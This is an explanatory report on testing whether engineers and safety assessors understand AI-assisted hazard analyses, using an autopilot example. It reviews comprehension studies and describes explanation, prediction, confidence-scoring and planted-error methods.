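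| White and colleagues | 20 students read short programs with and without a chatbot | 3.22 out of 4 with AI, 3.23 without | p = 0.98 |

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the most relevant to working engineers, because its participants were professional or freelance programmers. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. The paper reports that the group with AI scored 17% lower on the comprehension questions. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%, so the figure means percentage points. However, the difference in raw scores was 4.15 points out of 27, which is only about 15%. The interval around the estimate is wide enough that the true loss could be trivial or very large. The gap was biggest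 in the debugging questions and smallest in code reading, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison in advance. People without AI ran into more errors (a median of three against one), and Shen and Tamkin suggest that they learned from fixing them, which is plausible but untested.

In Bergh and Vassar's study, students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs than those who didn't, scoring 89% against 69% on automated tests, but remembered less about them. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately reproduce a line they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. The gap in overall scores had hardly changed after 48 hours, when the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the others 52%. The ChatGPT group therefore seems to have learned less initially, rather than forgotten faster. It had also spent less time on the work, which makes the cause harder to identify.

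In Balepur's experiment, both groups had AI. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The experiment therefore tested the effect of what the AI was allowed to do, and did not compare using AI with not using it. The agent's users did worse on recall and purpose questions but not clearly worse on questions about changes. Questions about changes come closest to measuring understanding, so this result may mean that the students still understood how their websites worked. But each student got at most three of these questions, and so short a test could easily miss a difference.

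In the same experiment, the quality of a student's finished website added little to predictions of their comprehension score. Balepur and colleagues found that students' background knowledge and the tool they used explained about 40% of the variation in scores. Adding website quality raised that to only 42%.

Qiao and colleagues gave their students part of a sports analytics application, about 3,800 lines long. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2 and took half as long over the first task, but their comprehension did not improve. The experiment is too small to show that comprehension stayed the same. All the students also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, and this familiarity may have hidden a loss of comprehension. In a later version of the paper, Qiao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alakmeh and colleagues and Balepur's experiment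 as consistent with their result. Balepur's experiment found a clear loss, so the three results may agree only in showing no improvement.

### When a test is too easy

In White's study, 20 students each read six Java programs of roughly 30 to 70 lines, three of them with help from Google's Gemini, and answered four questions about each program. They averaged 3.22 correct answers per program with AI and 3.23 without, which correspond to 193 and 194 correct answers out of 240. This looks like strong evidence that AI makes no difference to comprehension.

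Most of the questions were too easy for these students. Without AI, they got full marks on 35 of the 60 programs (58.3%). Their scores on those 35 could not have gone up, however much an assistant improved their understanding. This ceiling effect can also hide a loss of understanding, because a student who understood a program thoroughly and one who understood it just well enough would both get 4 out of 4.

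Even without the ceiling, the result would be less precise than it looks. If we treat the 60 quizzes in each condition as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points worse with AI to 0.4 points better, or about 9% of the four-point scale in either direction. White and colleagues are careful to describe their result as an absence of evidence for a benefit.

The study did find a difference in reaction time. While they worked, the students wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button whenever they felt it. People respond more slowly when the main task takes more of their attention. Responses were 11.2% slower with AI, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the AI was no longer available. The assistant evidently changed how hard the students were working, but reaction time doesn't measure understanding, and extra effort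 may help or hinder it.

An evaluator can largely avoid making the test too easy by piloting it on people who work without the tool. If many of them get full marks, the test needs harder questions. A sensible target is an average about halfway between guessing and full marks, which leaves room for scores to move either way. Qiao's students averaged 52% without Copilot and Bergh's 53% without ChatGPT, so neither test was too easy. A test can also be too hard, in which case both groups score near the level of guessing.

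Full marks are a problem only when a test is meant to compare groups. Every competent assessor should pass a test of the minimum she needs to know to approve a flight. The same set of questions will rarely suit both purposes.

### Delegating, asking and reading

Differences in the tasks may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. In four of them, members of the comparison group had to write or adapt code themselves. In White's, everyone read existing code and had to spend at least two and a half minutes on each program, so the AI replaced much less of the students' own thinking. An engineer who has an AI tool draft a hazard analysis is more like Shen and Tamkin's developers, while an assessor who asks a chatbot about a finished analysis is more like White's students. However, White's quiz was too easy to support the conclusion that assessors risk losing less understanding.

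How people used the assistant also mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns. Twelve of them asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code or after it. Their quiz averages work out at about 69%, roughly as good as the group that had no AI. The other twelve delegated the coding, drifted into delegating it, or had the assistant do their debugging, and they averaged about 33%. Qiao and colleagues similarly found that students with higher comprehension went from writing code back to looking at it 10.8 times on average, against 2.3 for the rest, and spent far less of their time reading Copilot's responses.

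People chose their own way of working, so these patterns do not prove that asking questions protects understanding. Perhaps the stronger programmers asked better questions and would have done well anyway. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes the assistance an experimenter assigns from the thinking a person does with it. These experiments assigned only the assistance. To find out whether asking for explanations helps, an evaluator would have to assign some people a version of the tool that explains and others a version that only answers.

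There is also evidence that AI can improve understanding. Fan describes a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, and those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

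Some tools are designed to explain code, such as Ivie, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It attaches short explanations to code that an assistant has just generated. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge it as evidence that AI can help people understand new code, in contrast to their own result with Copilot. The five findings above are newer but do not refute this evidence, because none came from testing such a tool. Participants in those studies mostly used general assistants to complete tasks, and some of Qiao's students said they had used Copilot to produce code rather than to understand it.

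*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covered 31 studies published between 2022 and 2024. It found that AI explanations were often inaccurate or unclear, and that novices struggled to ask for what they needed. Newer models' explanations are probably more accurate, but people can still skip them or fail to go back to the thing being explained. About a quarter of White's students let the AI's account largely replace reading the code, and one of them said they had missed vital information as a result.

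The experiments give fairly good evidence that people who have an AI tool do the writing learn less about the result, at least in the first hour or two, but they give no reason to expect the same loss from every tool. Evaluators should record how people used the tool, and should treat a version that explains its output as a separate product from one that only produces it.

### Asking people how well they understand

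Asking people to rate their own understanding is much easier than testing it, and researchers often do so. In several of these experiments, the ratings pointed in the same direction as the test results. Balepur's agent users rated their understanding of their code lower than the chatbot users did, and across individuals the ratings correlated with the test scores. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who worked without AI reported learning more. Ten of Qiao's 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the application.

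However, Shen and Tamkin's developers and Qiao's students gave these opinions after they had taken a test. Someone who has just struggled through 14 questions about a library has a good idea of how well she knows it, but an engineer who has only read a fluent hazard analysis has had no such warning. The illusion of explanatory depth is likely to be strongest then. White's students reacted measurably more slowly with AI but rated their workload about the same in both conditions, which shows how people can miss a change when nothing draws their attention to it. Ratings of effort are only indirect evidence about ratings of understanding.

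Self-ratings are also a poor way to tell whether someone understands enough. An engineer who gives herself four out of five may be comparing herself with colleagues, or with how she felt last week, and neither comparison shows whether she could trace a sensor fault. She may also have a reason to round up if a low rating would delay her project. Safety engineers may have less to calibrate their confidence against than programmers do, because a misunderstood hazard analysis can go years without causing trouble, while a misunderstood program tends to crash.

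Ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test. An evaluator can ask people to predict their score just before they begin. If those who used the AI tool overestimate their scores more than those who didn't, the tool has made them overconfident, and they will be less likely to ask for help when they need it. An evaluator can also act on a low rating without testing the assessor, because someone who says she doesn't understand a row has little reason to exaggerate.

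### A sample test for a hazard analysis

Suppose that the autopilot uses two sensors to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. It acts on the higher reading and pushes the nose down if that reading becomes too high. If the readings differ by more than 5 degrees for a full second, it disconnects and hands control to the pilot. The hazard table lists a faulty sensor as a cause of uncommanded pitch down, and the comparison between the sensors as the safeguard. A short test for the independent assessor might look like this.

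| Kind | Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which safeguard does the table give against a faulty sensor? | The comparison between the two sensors | The hazard table |
| Purpose | Why does the autopilot disconnect when the sensors disagree, instead of continuing with the higher reading? | It cannot tell which sensor is wrong, and the higher reading may be the false one | Design records |
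| Tracing | In level flight, one sensor starts to read 4 degrees too high. What does the autopilot do? | It stays connected, because the difference is below 5 degrees, and may push the nose down on a false reading | A simulator run |
| Consequence | The supplier connects both sensors to one heater circuit. Which rows would you reopen, and why? | Every row that relies on the comparison, because both sensors could freeze and agree on a wrong reading | Wiring drawings and two experts |
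| Transfer | Another system compares two airspeed probes in the same way. Name a fault it would miss. | Any fault that affects both probes equally, or an error too small to trigger the comparison | Two experts |

The tracing question is the most revealing of the five. Someone who has only learned the table will answer that the comparison catches the fault, because the table implies it. To answer correctly, she has to know how the autopilot works, and working out the answer will show her that the safeguard has a gap. She can answer the recall question by repeating the table, whether or not the table is right, so that question should carry little weight. It might still help check whether the engineer who edited the generated table read it.

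Much of the method carries over from programming. An evaluator can use the same kinds of question, check whether people who have not seen the analysis can guess the answers, and keep the markers from knowing which participants used the AI tool.

The answer key is harder to write. Anyone can usually check the answer to a question about what a program does by running the program. The simulator can be used to check the tracing question in the same way, but no simulation can show which rows an engineer ought to reopen, so that part of the key depends on the two experts.

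A hazard analysis can also fail because of what it leaves out. All but one of these questions start from something in the table or the design behind it. An assessor could answer all of those correctly without noticing that the table has no row for a pilot who fails to take over when the autopilot disconnects.

Small teams also make it harder to check the questions themselves. Shen and Tamkin could try out their questions on 186 people, but a company may have only six engineers who know the autopilot well. With six people, an evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone whether a question is too hard or its answer key is wrong. She can ask engineers from a neighbouring project to try the questions and talk through their reasoning, which often exposes an ambiguous question after two or three attempts. She will also need a second set of equivalent questions, because everyone in a team of six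 will hear about the heater circuit question within a day.

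## Asking people to explain and to predict

The wording of a comprehension test helps the person who takes it. An assessor who reads "Why does the autopilot disconnect when the sensors disagree?" learns that it does disconnect and that the reason is worth knowing. In an explanation task, she has to explain the system or argument in her own words, so she must work out what matters and how the parts connect. In a prediction task, she has to say what will happen after a change she has not seen before. Recognising the right answer doesn't help with either task, but both take longer to run and mark than a quiz.

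### The illusion of explanatory depth

Much of the evidence that explaining exposes shallow understanding comes from experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how it worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Many later experiments use a shorter version, in which people rate their understanding, explain and rate it again.

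People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. According to Gaviria and Corredor, Johnson and colleagues used two of the original studies to calculate a drop of 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before explaining would be higher than about 69% of the ratings afterward.

The illusion mostly concerns mechanisms. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) points out that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives much more accurately. An engineer may therefore be right that she knows the certification procedure but wrongly believe she knows why the autopilot pitches down. Training does not remove the problem. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. It is less clear whether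 rushed reviewers are more prone to the illusion. When Gaviria and Corredor put students under time pressure and gave them a distracting memory task, these conditions did not directly increase the illusion.

Later experiments show that the drop in ratings is hard to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five unexplained things, so someone who had tried to explain a zipper became less sure how snow forms. In two of the three experiments, a control group copied out an irrelevant paragraph instead of explaining. Their ratings fell too, in one case by about half as much as those of the people who explained. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, also found a drop for unexplained devices,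 and part of the effect lasted a week. Wilson mentions that regression to the mean could also account for the drop, since an unusually high first rating may be partly an error and would tend to come down the second time anyway.

An evaluator therefore can't tell from a lower rating which part of the hazard table an engineer has failed to understand. To test whether an AI tool inflates people's confidence, she also needs a control group that writes about something else between the two ratings. Gaviria and Corredor calculated that detecting a drop of the original size takes 64 people in each condition, which is far more than most safety teams have. The evaluator will usually learn more by marking the engineer's explanation.

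### When the explanation comes from an AI

AI tools may strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Wilson describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people said they understood made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the knowledge was easy to obtain. An engineer whose assistant can explain any row of the table on request may likewise feel that they understand the table better.

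The direct evidence is mixed. *Irresponsible Counselors (2026)* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)*, people read a language model's explanations of its own answers and then predicted how it would answer altered questions. Both their confidence and their accuracy rose. Explanations can evidently produce real understanding as well as the feeling of it, and only a test of prediction can tell the two apart. Neither result carries over directly to safety assessors, because both experiments tested how well people understand an AI model, whereas an assessor has to understand an aircraft that an AI tool has described.

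### Narratives, teaching and the one-page account

Bloomfield proposes asking reviewers to translate the formal structure of an assurance case into a coherent narrative. Suppose the autopilot's case claims that a single sensor fault will not cause a dangerous pitch-down. Two claims support it: comparing the sensors' readings catches the fault, and the pilot can recover once the autopilot disconnects. A simulator report supports each.

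Someone who has only followed the diagram will repeat that two claims support the top claim and that a report supports each, while someone who understands the argument will explain that a bad sensor soon disagrees with the good one, that the autopilot then disengages, and that the pilot has time to level off. She might add that the argument works only if the error is large enough to trigger the comparison and the pilot is ready to fly. Neither condition appears in the diagram, so she could not have supplied them by rewording the boxes.

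Barrett and colleagues use a spoken version for RobotCorp. The decision-maker explains one part of the safety argument at a high level, unaided, to someone who has never seen it. She passes if the listener can restate the argument without hearing it again, and fails if the listener needs extensive clarification. They call the longer version, with 15 minutes of questions, a teach-back.

Asking the listener to restate the argument is a better check than asking whether the explanation was clear. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues (2025)* compared a basic and an enhanced set-up of language models that explained topics such as sleep. People rated the enhanced version as better at building an explanation with them, but understood the topics about equally well with either. A listener can also restate a wrong explanation perfectly, so an expert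 should compare the restatement with an answer key drawn from the design data. Each candidate should have a new listener, because anyone will know the argument after two sessions.

Another of Barrett's tasks is to write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line operator with no background in assurance. The writer passes if the operator can then answer basic questions correctly and an expert's spot check finds no misleading simplifications. For the autopilot, the reader could be a pilot who will fly the test but has never read a safety case. The writer can't rely on terms such as "residual risk" and has to decide what to leave out. "The autopilot switches itself off if a sensor fails" is short and clear, but it would leave the pilot unprepared for an error of 4 degrees, which doesn't disconnect the autopilot.

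As with RobotCorp's other written tests, somebody has to supervise the writing. Otherwise the evaluator should rely on the spoken tasks.

### Marking an explanation

A marker who gives an overall impression out of ten tends to reward confidence, good structure and the right vocabulary. To avoid this, an expert can list, before anyone takes the test, the causal steps that a complete explanation needs. Psychologists already analyse explanations in a similar way. Wilson reports that, in earlier work with Marsh, the number of causal links in people's explanations predicted how far their ratings fell.

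Suppose the evaluator asks how one faulty sensor could push the aircraft's nose down, and what limits the harm. She should word the question carefully. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains that people tend to confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. If she asked only how the safeguard "works", someone might just tell her which light comes on. The rubric might look like this.

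| Causal step, worth one mark | Fluent answer worth nothing | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives a reading that is falsely high | "Sensor integrity is compromised" | What if the faulty sensor read too low instead? |
| The autopilot acts on the higher reading, so the false one takes effect | "The system processes the sensor data" | What would change if it used the average of the two? |
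| It pushes the nose down once that reading is too high | "This could create an unsafe condition" | Why would pushing the nose down be right if the reading were true? |
| It disconnects only if the readings differ by more than 5 degrees for a full second | "Redundancy mitigates the fault" | The readings differ by 20 degrees for half a second. Does it disconnect? |
| The pilot then has to take over and recover | "Control returns safely to the crew" | What does the argument assume about the pilot at that moment? |

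The markers should also credit correct steps that the expert missed. They should note any false steps too, because otherwise someone could get five marks by listing every mechanism she can think of.

Two people should mark each explanation separately, from a typed transcript that hides the speaker's name and whether she used the AI tool. A transcript also removes a confident voice, though it keeps the confident wording. The evaluator then checks how far the markers agree. Say they mark eight assessors on the five steps, which makes 40 decisions, and agree on 34 of them, or 85%. This sounds high, but if each marker awarded the mark 30 times out of 40, they would agree on 62.5% of the decisions by chance alone (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two markers, corrects for this:

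(0.85 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.6

A score of 0.6 means the markers achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Bergh and Vassar used, has a similar scale. A score at this level often means the rubric doesn't specify how explicit a step must be. The markers should settle such points on practice transcripts before they see real ones.

### Fluent answers and follow-up questions

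Even with a rubric, the most common failure will probably be markers mistaking fluent speech for understanding. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning (2025)* gives an example of judges misled by appearance. Language models wrote explanations to help people learn a strategy, and other language models rated them. The highly rated explanations gave learners no advantage over working alone, whereas brief ones written by experts helped learners who had started well. The generated explanations were better structured but wordier, and the judging criteria did not penalise the extra complexity. The comparisons between groups of learners were exploratory, and they concern explanations that people read rather than gave, but they are still a good reason not to let a chatbot mark the transcripts on general quality.

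An AI tool makes the problem worse because it gives people phrases to repeat. An engineer who has spent an afternoon reading a generated analysis of the autopilot can probably say that "dissimilar monitoring provides robust fault detection". She may even have learned the five steps in order, in which case a marker using a rubric would give her full marks.

To tell whether an engineer understands an explanation or has memorised it, the questioner can change one step and ask what happens next. An engineer who understands the second step can work out that a sensor reading too low has no effect at first, because the autopilot uses the higher reading, which is correct. If she has only memorised the step, she has no prepared answer and may say that the comparison would detect the fault. That is true only if the error is large enough and lasts long enough, which the questioner can also ask about.

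The questioner should let each person finish before asking anything, so that the markers can score the unprompted account and the answers separately. Everyone should get neutrally worded questions from the same list, because a questioner who likes someone may supply the answer. Follow-up questions help people who understand the system but explain it briefly or are working in a second language. They may score two out of five on the unprompted account and then answer every question correctly.

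Running the prediction task first prevents the explanation task from improving people's predictions. Meyers and colleagues note that explaining a topic often teaches people more than reading about it twice. If the explanation task comes first, some people will notice a gap in their understanding, think it through and do better on the predictions that follow.

### Predicting the effects of hidden changes

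Prediction is a harder test than explanation because the system's behavior determines the right answer, and good phrasing can't make up for a wrong one. An expert prepares several changes to the system and keeps them hidden until the test. For each change, the person being tested writes down what she thinks will happen and how confident she is, and only then sees the answer. The hidden changes for RobotCorp include code that bypasses the safety checks, a second copy of the coding agent, and a customer who will tolerate at most $1 million of harm. For the autopilot, the expert might make it disconnect after three seconds instead of one, and ask whether a given sensor fault would now push the nose down. The answer comes from running the changed system in the simulator.

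Barrett and colleagues suggest several criteria for passing such tests, some stricter than others. One test on the safety justification requires only that the prediction and the outcome are both recorded before anyone compares them, so a person would pass even if every prediction was wrong. In the test on simulated attacks, the decision-maker passes if every surprise traces back to a gap she had already listed. This rewards honesty about what she doesn't know, but she could also pass by making the list long enough to cover any surprise.

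The choice of changes can also affect the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that the benefit of an explanation depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. The explanations also made people less likely to repeat the model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. An assessor could likewise wrongly assume that the autopilot will behave as before. The set of changes should therefore include some that matter and some that don't, and an evaluator comparing two groups should give both the same set.

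RobotCorp's pass mark for the hidden changes was at least five "correct or well-reasoned" predictions out of six. Six is too few if the predictions are simple yes-or-no answers. The table shows how often people with different levels of accuracy would pass with six predictions and with twelve.

| How often the person is right | Chance of at least 5 out of 6 | Chance of at least 10 out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
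| 50% (tossing a coin) | 11% | 2% |
| 70% | 42% | 25% |
| 90% | 89% | 89% |

With six predictions, someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of passing. Using twelve would fail more of these people without failing more of those who are right 90% of the time. Open questions, such as which rows of the hazard table an engineer would have to revise, are much harder to guess, so six might be enough. But a marker could then use the words "or well-reasoned" to pass a wrong answer because it sounded sensible, which brings back the problem of fluency. The evaluator should score correct answers and good reasoning separately.

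### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes into account how sure a person was of each prediction, which a count of correct answers does not. For each prediction, the evaluator takes the probability the person gave of being right, subtracts 1 if they were right or 0 if they were wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, however many predictions are right.

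Suppose two assessors each get five predictions out of six right. One is always 95% sure, and the other is always 80% sure.

- Always 95% sure: (5 × 0.05² + 0.95²) ÷ 6 = 0.1525
- Always 80% sure: (5 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 6 = 0.14

The less confident assessor does better, because she was 80% sure and was right 83% of the time. Her colleague was 95% sure, which means expecting one error in 20, but was wrong once in six. In a safety review, someone who is 95% sure may not ask for another simulator run, so their one mistake is more likely to get through.

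With so few predictions, though, the ranking could easily have been different. Had both assessors got all six right, the more confident one would have had the better score, 0.0025 against 0.04. Her confidence level gives the better score in the long run if she is right more than 87.5% of the time, but six answers are too few to tell whether she is. For one person, the individual mistakes are more useful than the average score. Barrett and colleagues have the decision-maker record every confident but wrong prediction in her register of gaps. The average Brier score is more useful for comparing groups that worked with and without the AI tool, when each group has made many predictions.

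### Experts who cannot say what they know

Some people understand far more than they can put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An experienced flight-test engineer might look at a sensor trace and say that the probe is icing up, but be unable to explain what she saw. She might earn two marks out of five on the rubric above, and an evaluator who trusted that score would remove one of the best people on the project.

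However, someone under the illusion of explanatory depth would describe herself in the same way, because she also feels that she knows how the autopilot works but cannot quite explain it. A prediction test can distinguish her from the flight-test engineer because it does not require either of them to give reasons. If the engineer correctly predicts the effects of most of the hidden changes, she understands something that her rubric score did not reflect. She could also show what she knows by diagnosing faults in the simulator.

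However, tacit knowledge usually comes from long experience with feedback, and her feedback came from earlier aircraft. If the new autopilot combines its sensors in an unfamiliar way, her instincts may be wrong without feeling any different. Some of the hidden changes should therefore involve the autopilot's new features.

Some jobs also require people to explain their judgements. An independent assessor has to persuade designers to change things, and the head of certification has to account for the risk he accepts. If neither can say why a row of the hazard table is acceptable, nobody else can challenge the judgement or tell whether it still holds after the supplier changes the sensor. An evaluator should therefore count a poor explanation from either of them as a failure, even when their predictions are good. The evaluator might give more weight to prediction for the engineer who maintains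 the table, and pair her with a colleague who can write down the reasons.

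## Challenge sessions with planted errors

An assessor who can explain a sound analysis may still approve a flawed one. Explanation and prediction tasks test whether she knows how the system works, but much of her job is noticing when somebody else has described it wrongly. In a challenge session, the evaluator gives her a plausible analysis with planted errors, and she has to find them and say what is wrong.

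Bloomfield suggests showing reviewers automated output that is plausible but logically flawed, to find out whether they can judge the theories (reusable rules) behind a generated argument.

Barrett and colleagues devised two such tests for RobotCorp but ran neither. In one, an expert plants a single error somewhere in the safety case and records whether the decision-maker caught it, and how. In the other, the expert plants two or three substantial errors in an analysis of the system, and the decision-maker doesn't know how many there are. She passes only if she finds and explains them all. Objecting to a sound passage doesn't count against her, as long as she argues her objection well.

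### Choosing the errors

The table gives four kinds of error that an evaluator could plant in an analysis of the autopilot.

| Kind of error | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "The autopilot disconnects if the readings differ by more than 5 degrees for a tenth of a second" (it actually takes a full second) | Checking the design data |
| Broken inference | "The comparison catches differences above 5 degrees, so a faulty sensor cannot push the nose down" | Seeing that smaller errors get through |
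| Irrelevant evidence | As proof that the comparison catches faults, the analysis cites a simulator run in which both sensors worked | Opening the report and asking what the run tested |
| Assumption false in this setting | The pilot takes over within three seconds, a figure from flights with two pilots, but this aircraft will carry one | Knowing how people will fly the aircraft |

Wrong numbers are the easiest errors to plant and mark, but someone can find them by comparing two documents without understanding either, so other kinds of error should make up most of the session. The AI tool's earlier drafts are a good source of errors, because engineers will already have corrected real mistakes in them. However, these include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Omitted hazards need a separate measure. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology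 papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions.

The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, and the weakest missed most errors at every level. If an assessor misses a blatant error, she may not have read the passage. Missing a subtle one means little unless other competent people catch it, which the evaluator can check in a pilot.

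A planted error may also be harmless, or not an error at all. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a simple check. Reviewers saw an original experiment design beside an altered version and chose the sounder one. They then learned what had been changed and judged whether it was a fair and consequential flaw. Two engineers who will not take the test could compare the original and altered versions of the autopilot's analysis in the same way. If they prefer the altered version, or think the flaw makes no difference, the evaluator should drop that error.

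Reviewers may spot a planted error just because it reads awkwardly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an audit of 50 contradictions that a language model had written into papers. Raters found that 34% did not fit the sentences around them, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The evaluator should rewrite the surrounding sentences to agree with the error, and also reword some correct passages, so that reviewers can't use awkward transitions to find the errors.

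### Warnings and records

People behave more naturally if they don't know that errors have been planted, but then the company is deceiving its own staff, and somebody may act on a false analysis before learning the truth. It is fairer to tell participants that some documents may contain planted errors, without saying which documents or how many errors. Including a few clean documents keeps participants from assuming that every document contains an error.

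Participants should work under supervision and without an AI assistant. The best single system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 errors, so a reviewer with a chatbot might do well without understanding much. If assessors normally use an assistant, the evaluator can run a second session with it and report the two scores separately.

The greatest danger is that a planted error ends up in the real safety case. The evaluator should plant errors only in copies, store those copies away from the project's files and list every error before the session. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes an experiment that trained doctors in peer review using published papers with ten deliberate errors each. The researchers got permission from the papers' corresponding authors and kept the list of errors in a separate file.

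At the end of the session, the evaluator should show participants every planted error and collect the copies. She should also keep the copies out of any archive that the company's AI tools search, or the false disconnection time could appear in the next analysis they generate. If a participant finds an error that nobody planted, the project team needs to correct it in the real document.

### Bugs planted in working code

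The closest experiment to a challenge session comes from programming. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig gave three small programming tasks to 35 students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Different people got different tasks in each condition, so one easy task could not explain the results.

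The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, convert percentages to grades and calculate invoices. The experimenter tested every solution and sent back those that failed, so people began the next stage with working code.

The experimenter then planted errors by hand, for example by adding one to a number, reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus. Each participant's two programs got four errors apiece. A ready-made solution to the third task, which they had never seen, got five, so that participants could not assume every program had four. Participants learned about this stage only after they had finished programming, because Oertel and colleagues did not want them to study the code unusually closely. The participants then searched for errors without the assistant or any other help.

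| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marks that were wrong | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

People checked their own code 20% faster than the code they had written with AI. They also found more of the errors in it, 124 of 140 compared with 112 of 140 in the AI-assisted code. This is a relative difference of 11%, or 8.6 percentage points.

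The statistical support for this difference is modest. Oertel and colleagues tested a combined measure, the time taken per error found, and did not report a separate test for the number of errors. Time per error was 21.7% lower for self-written code than for AI-assisted code (p = 0.043), but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%. The difference between AI-assisted and unseen code is much clearer. Time per error was 52.3% lower for AI-assisted code (p < 0.001), with an interval of about 40% to 62%. People who had prompted the assistant and fitted its output into a working program evidently knew that program far better than one they had not seen. Most of the unseen solutions also came from a language model, so this difference reflects familiarity rather than whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

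People who took more of their final code from the assistant needed longer to find each error, as did those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both took even longer than the two habits separately would predict (p = 0.002). The researchers had not planned this analysis. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, heavy reliance on the assistant may be a sign of weak understanding as well as a cause of it.

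The assistant saved people about ten minutes of programming on average, and searching for the errors took them half a minute longer. That is worthwhile if only time matters, but they also missed more errors. The programs were tiny, and everyone searched them the same day they were written. An engineer who reopens a generated hazard analysis two years later may be at a much larger disadvantage, or may have forgotten so much that they would do no better with one they had written themselves.

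The search may have measured recall more than comprehension, as Oertel and colleagues acknowledge. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. An engineer who maintains her own table would still benefit from remembering it, but an independent assessor always reviews analysis she didn't write. For her, the experiment is better evidence that planted-error tests can detect differences in familiarity than that AI assistance harms her review.

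### Counting hits and false alarms

RobotCorp's rule on false alarms lets a decision-maker find all the errors and pass by objecting to every paragraph, as long as each objection comes with a reasonable argument. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often people object to sound passages as well as how often they catch faulty ones.

To measure this, she can divide the material into items, each a single claim or step in the argument. Suppose 10 of 30 items contain a planted error and the other 20 are sound. Flagging a faulty item is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. Reviewer A flags 8 of the 10 faulty items and 4 of the 20 sound ones. Reviewer B flags 6 faulty items and 1 sound one. Reviewer A caught more errors but also flags items more readily, so it isn't obvious which reviewer is better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

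Researchers who study airport baggage screening and similar tasks often combine the two rates in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. The idea is that every item looks suspicious to some degree, and a reviewer flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. d′ estimates how far apart faulty and sound items are in her mind, wherever she sets that threshold:

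d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.842 and 5% into −1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound items equally often scores 0.

- Reviewer A: 0.842 − (−0.842) = 1.68
- Reviewer B: 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90

By this measure, B discriminates better although A catches more.

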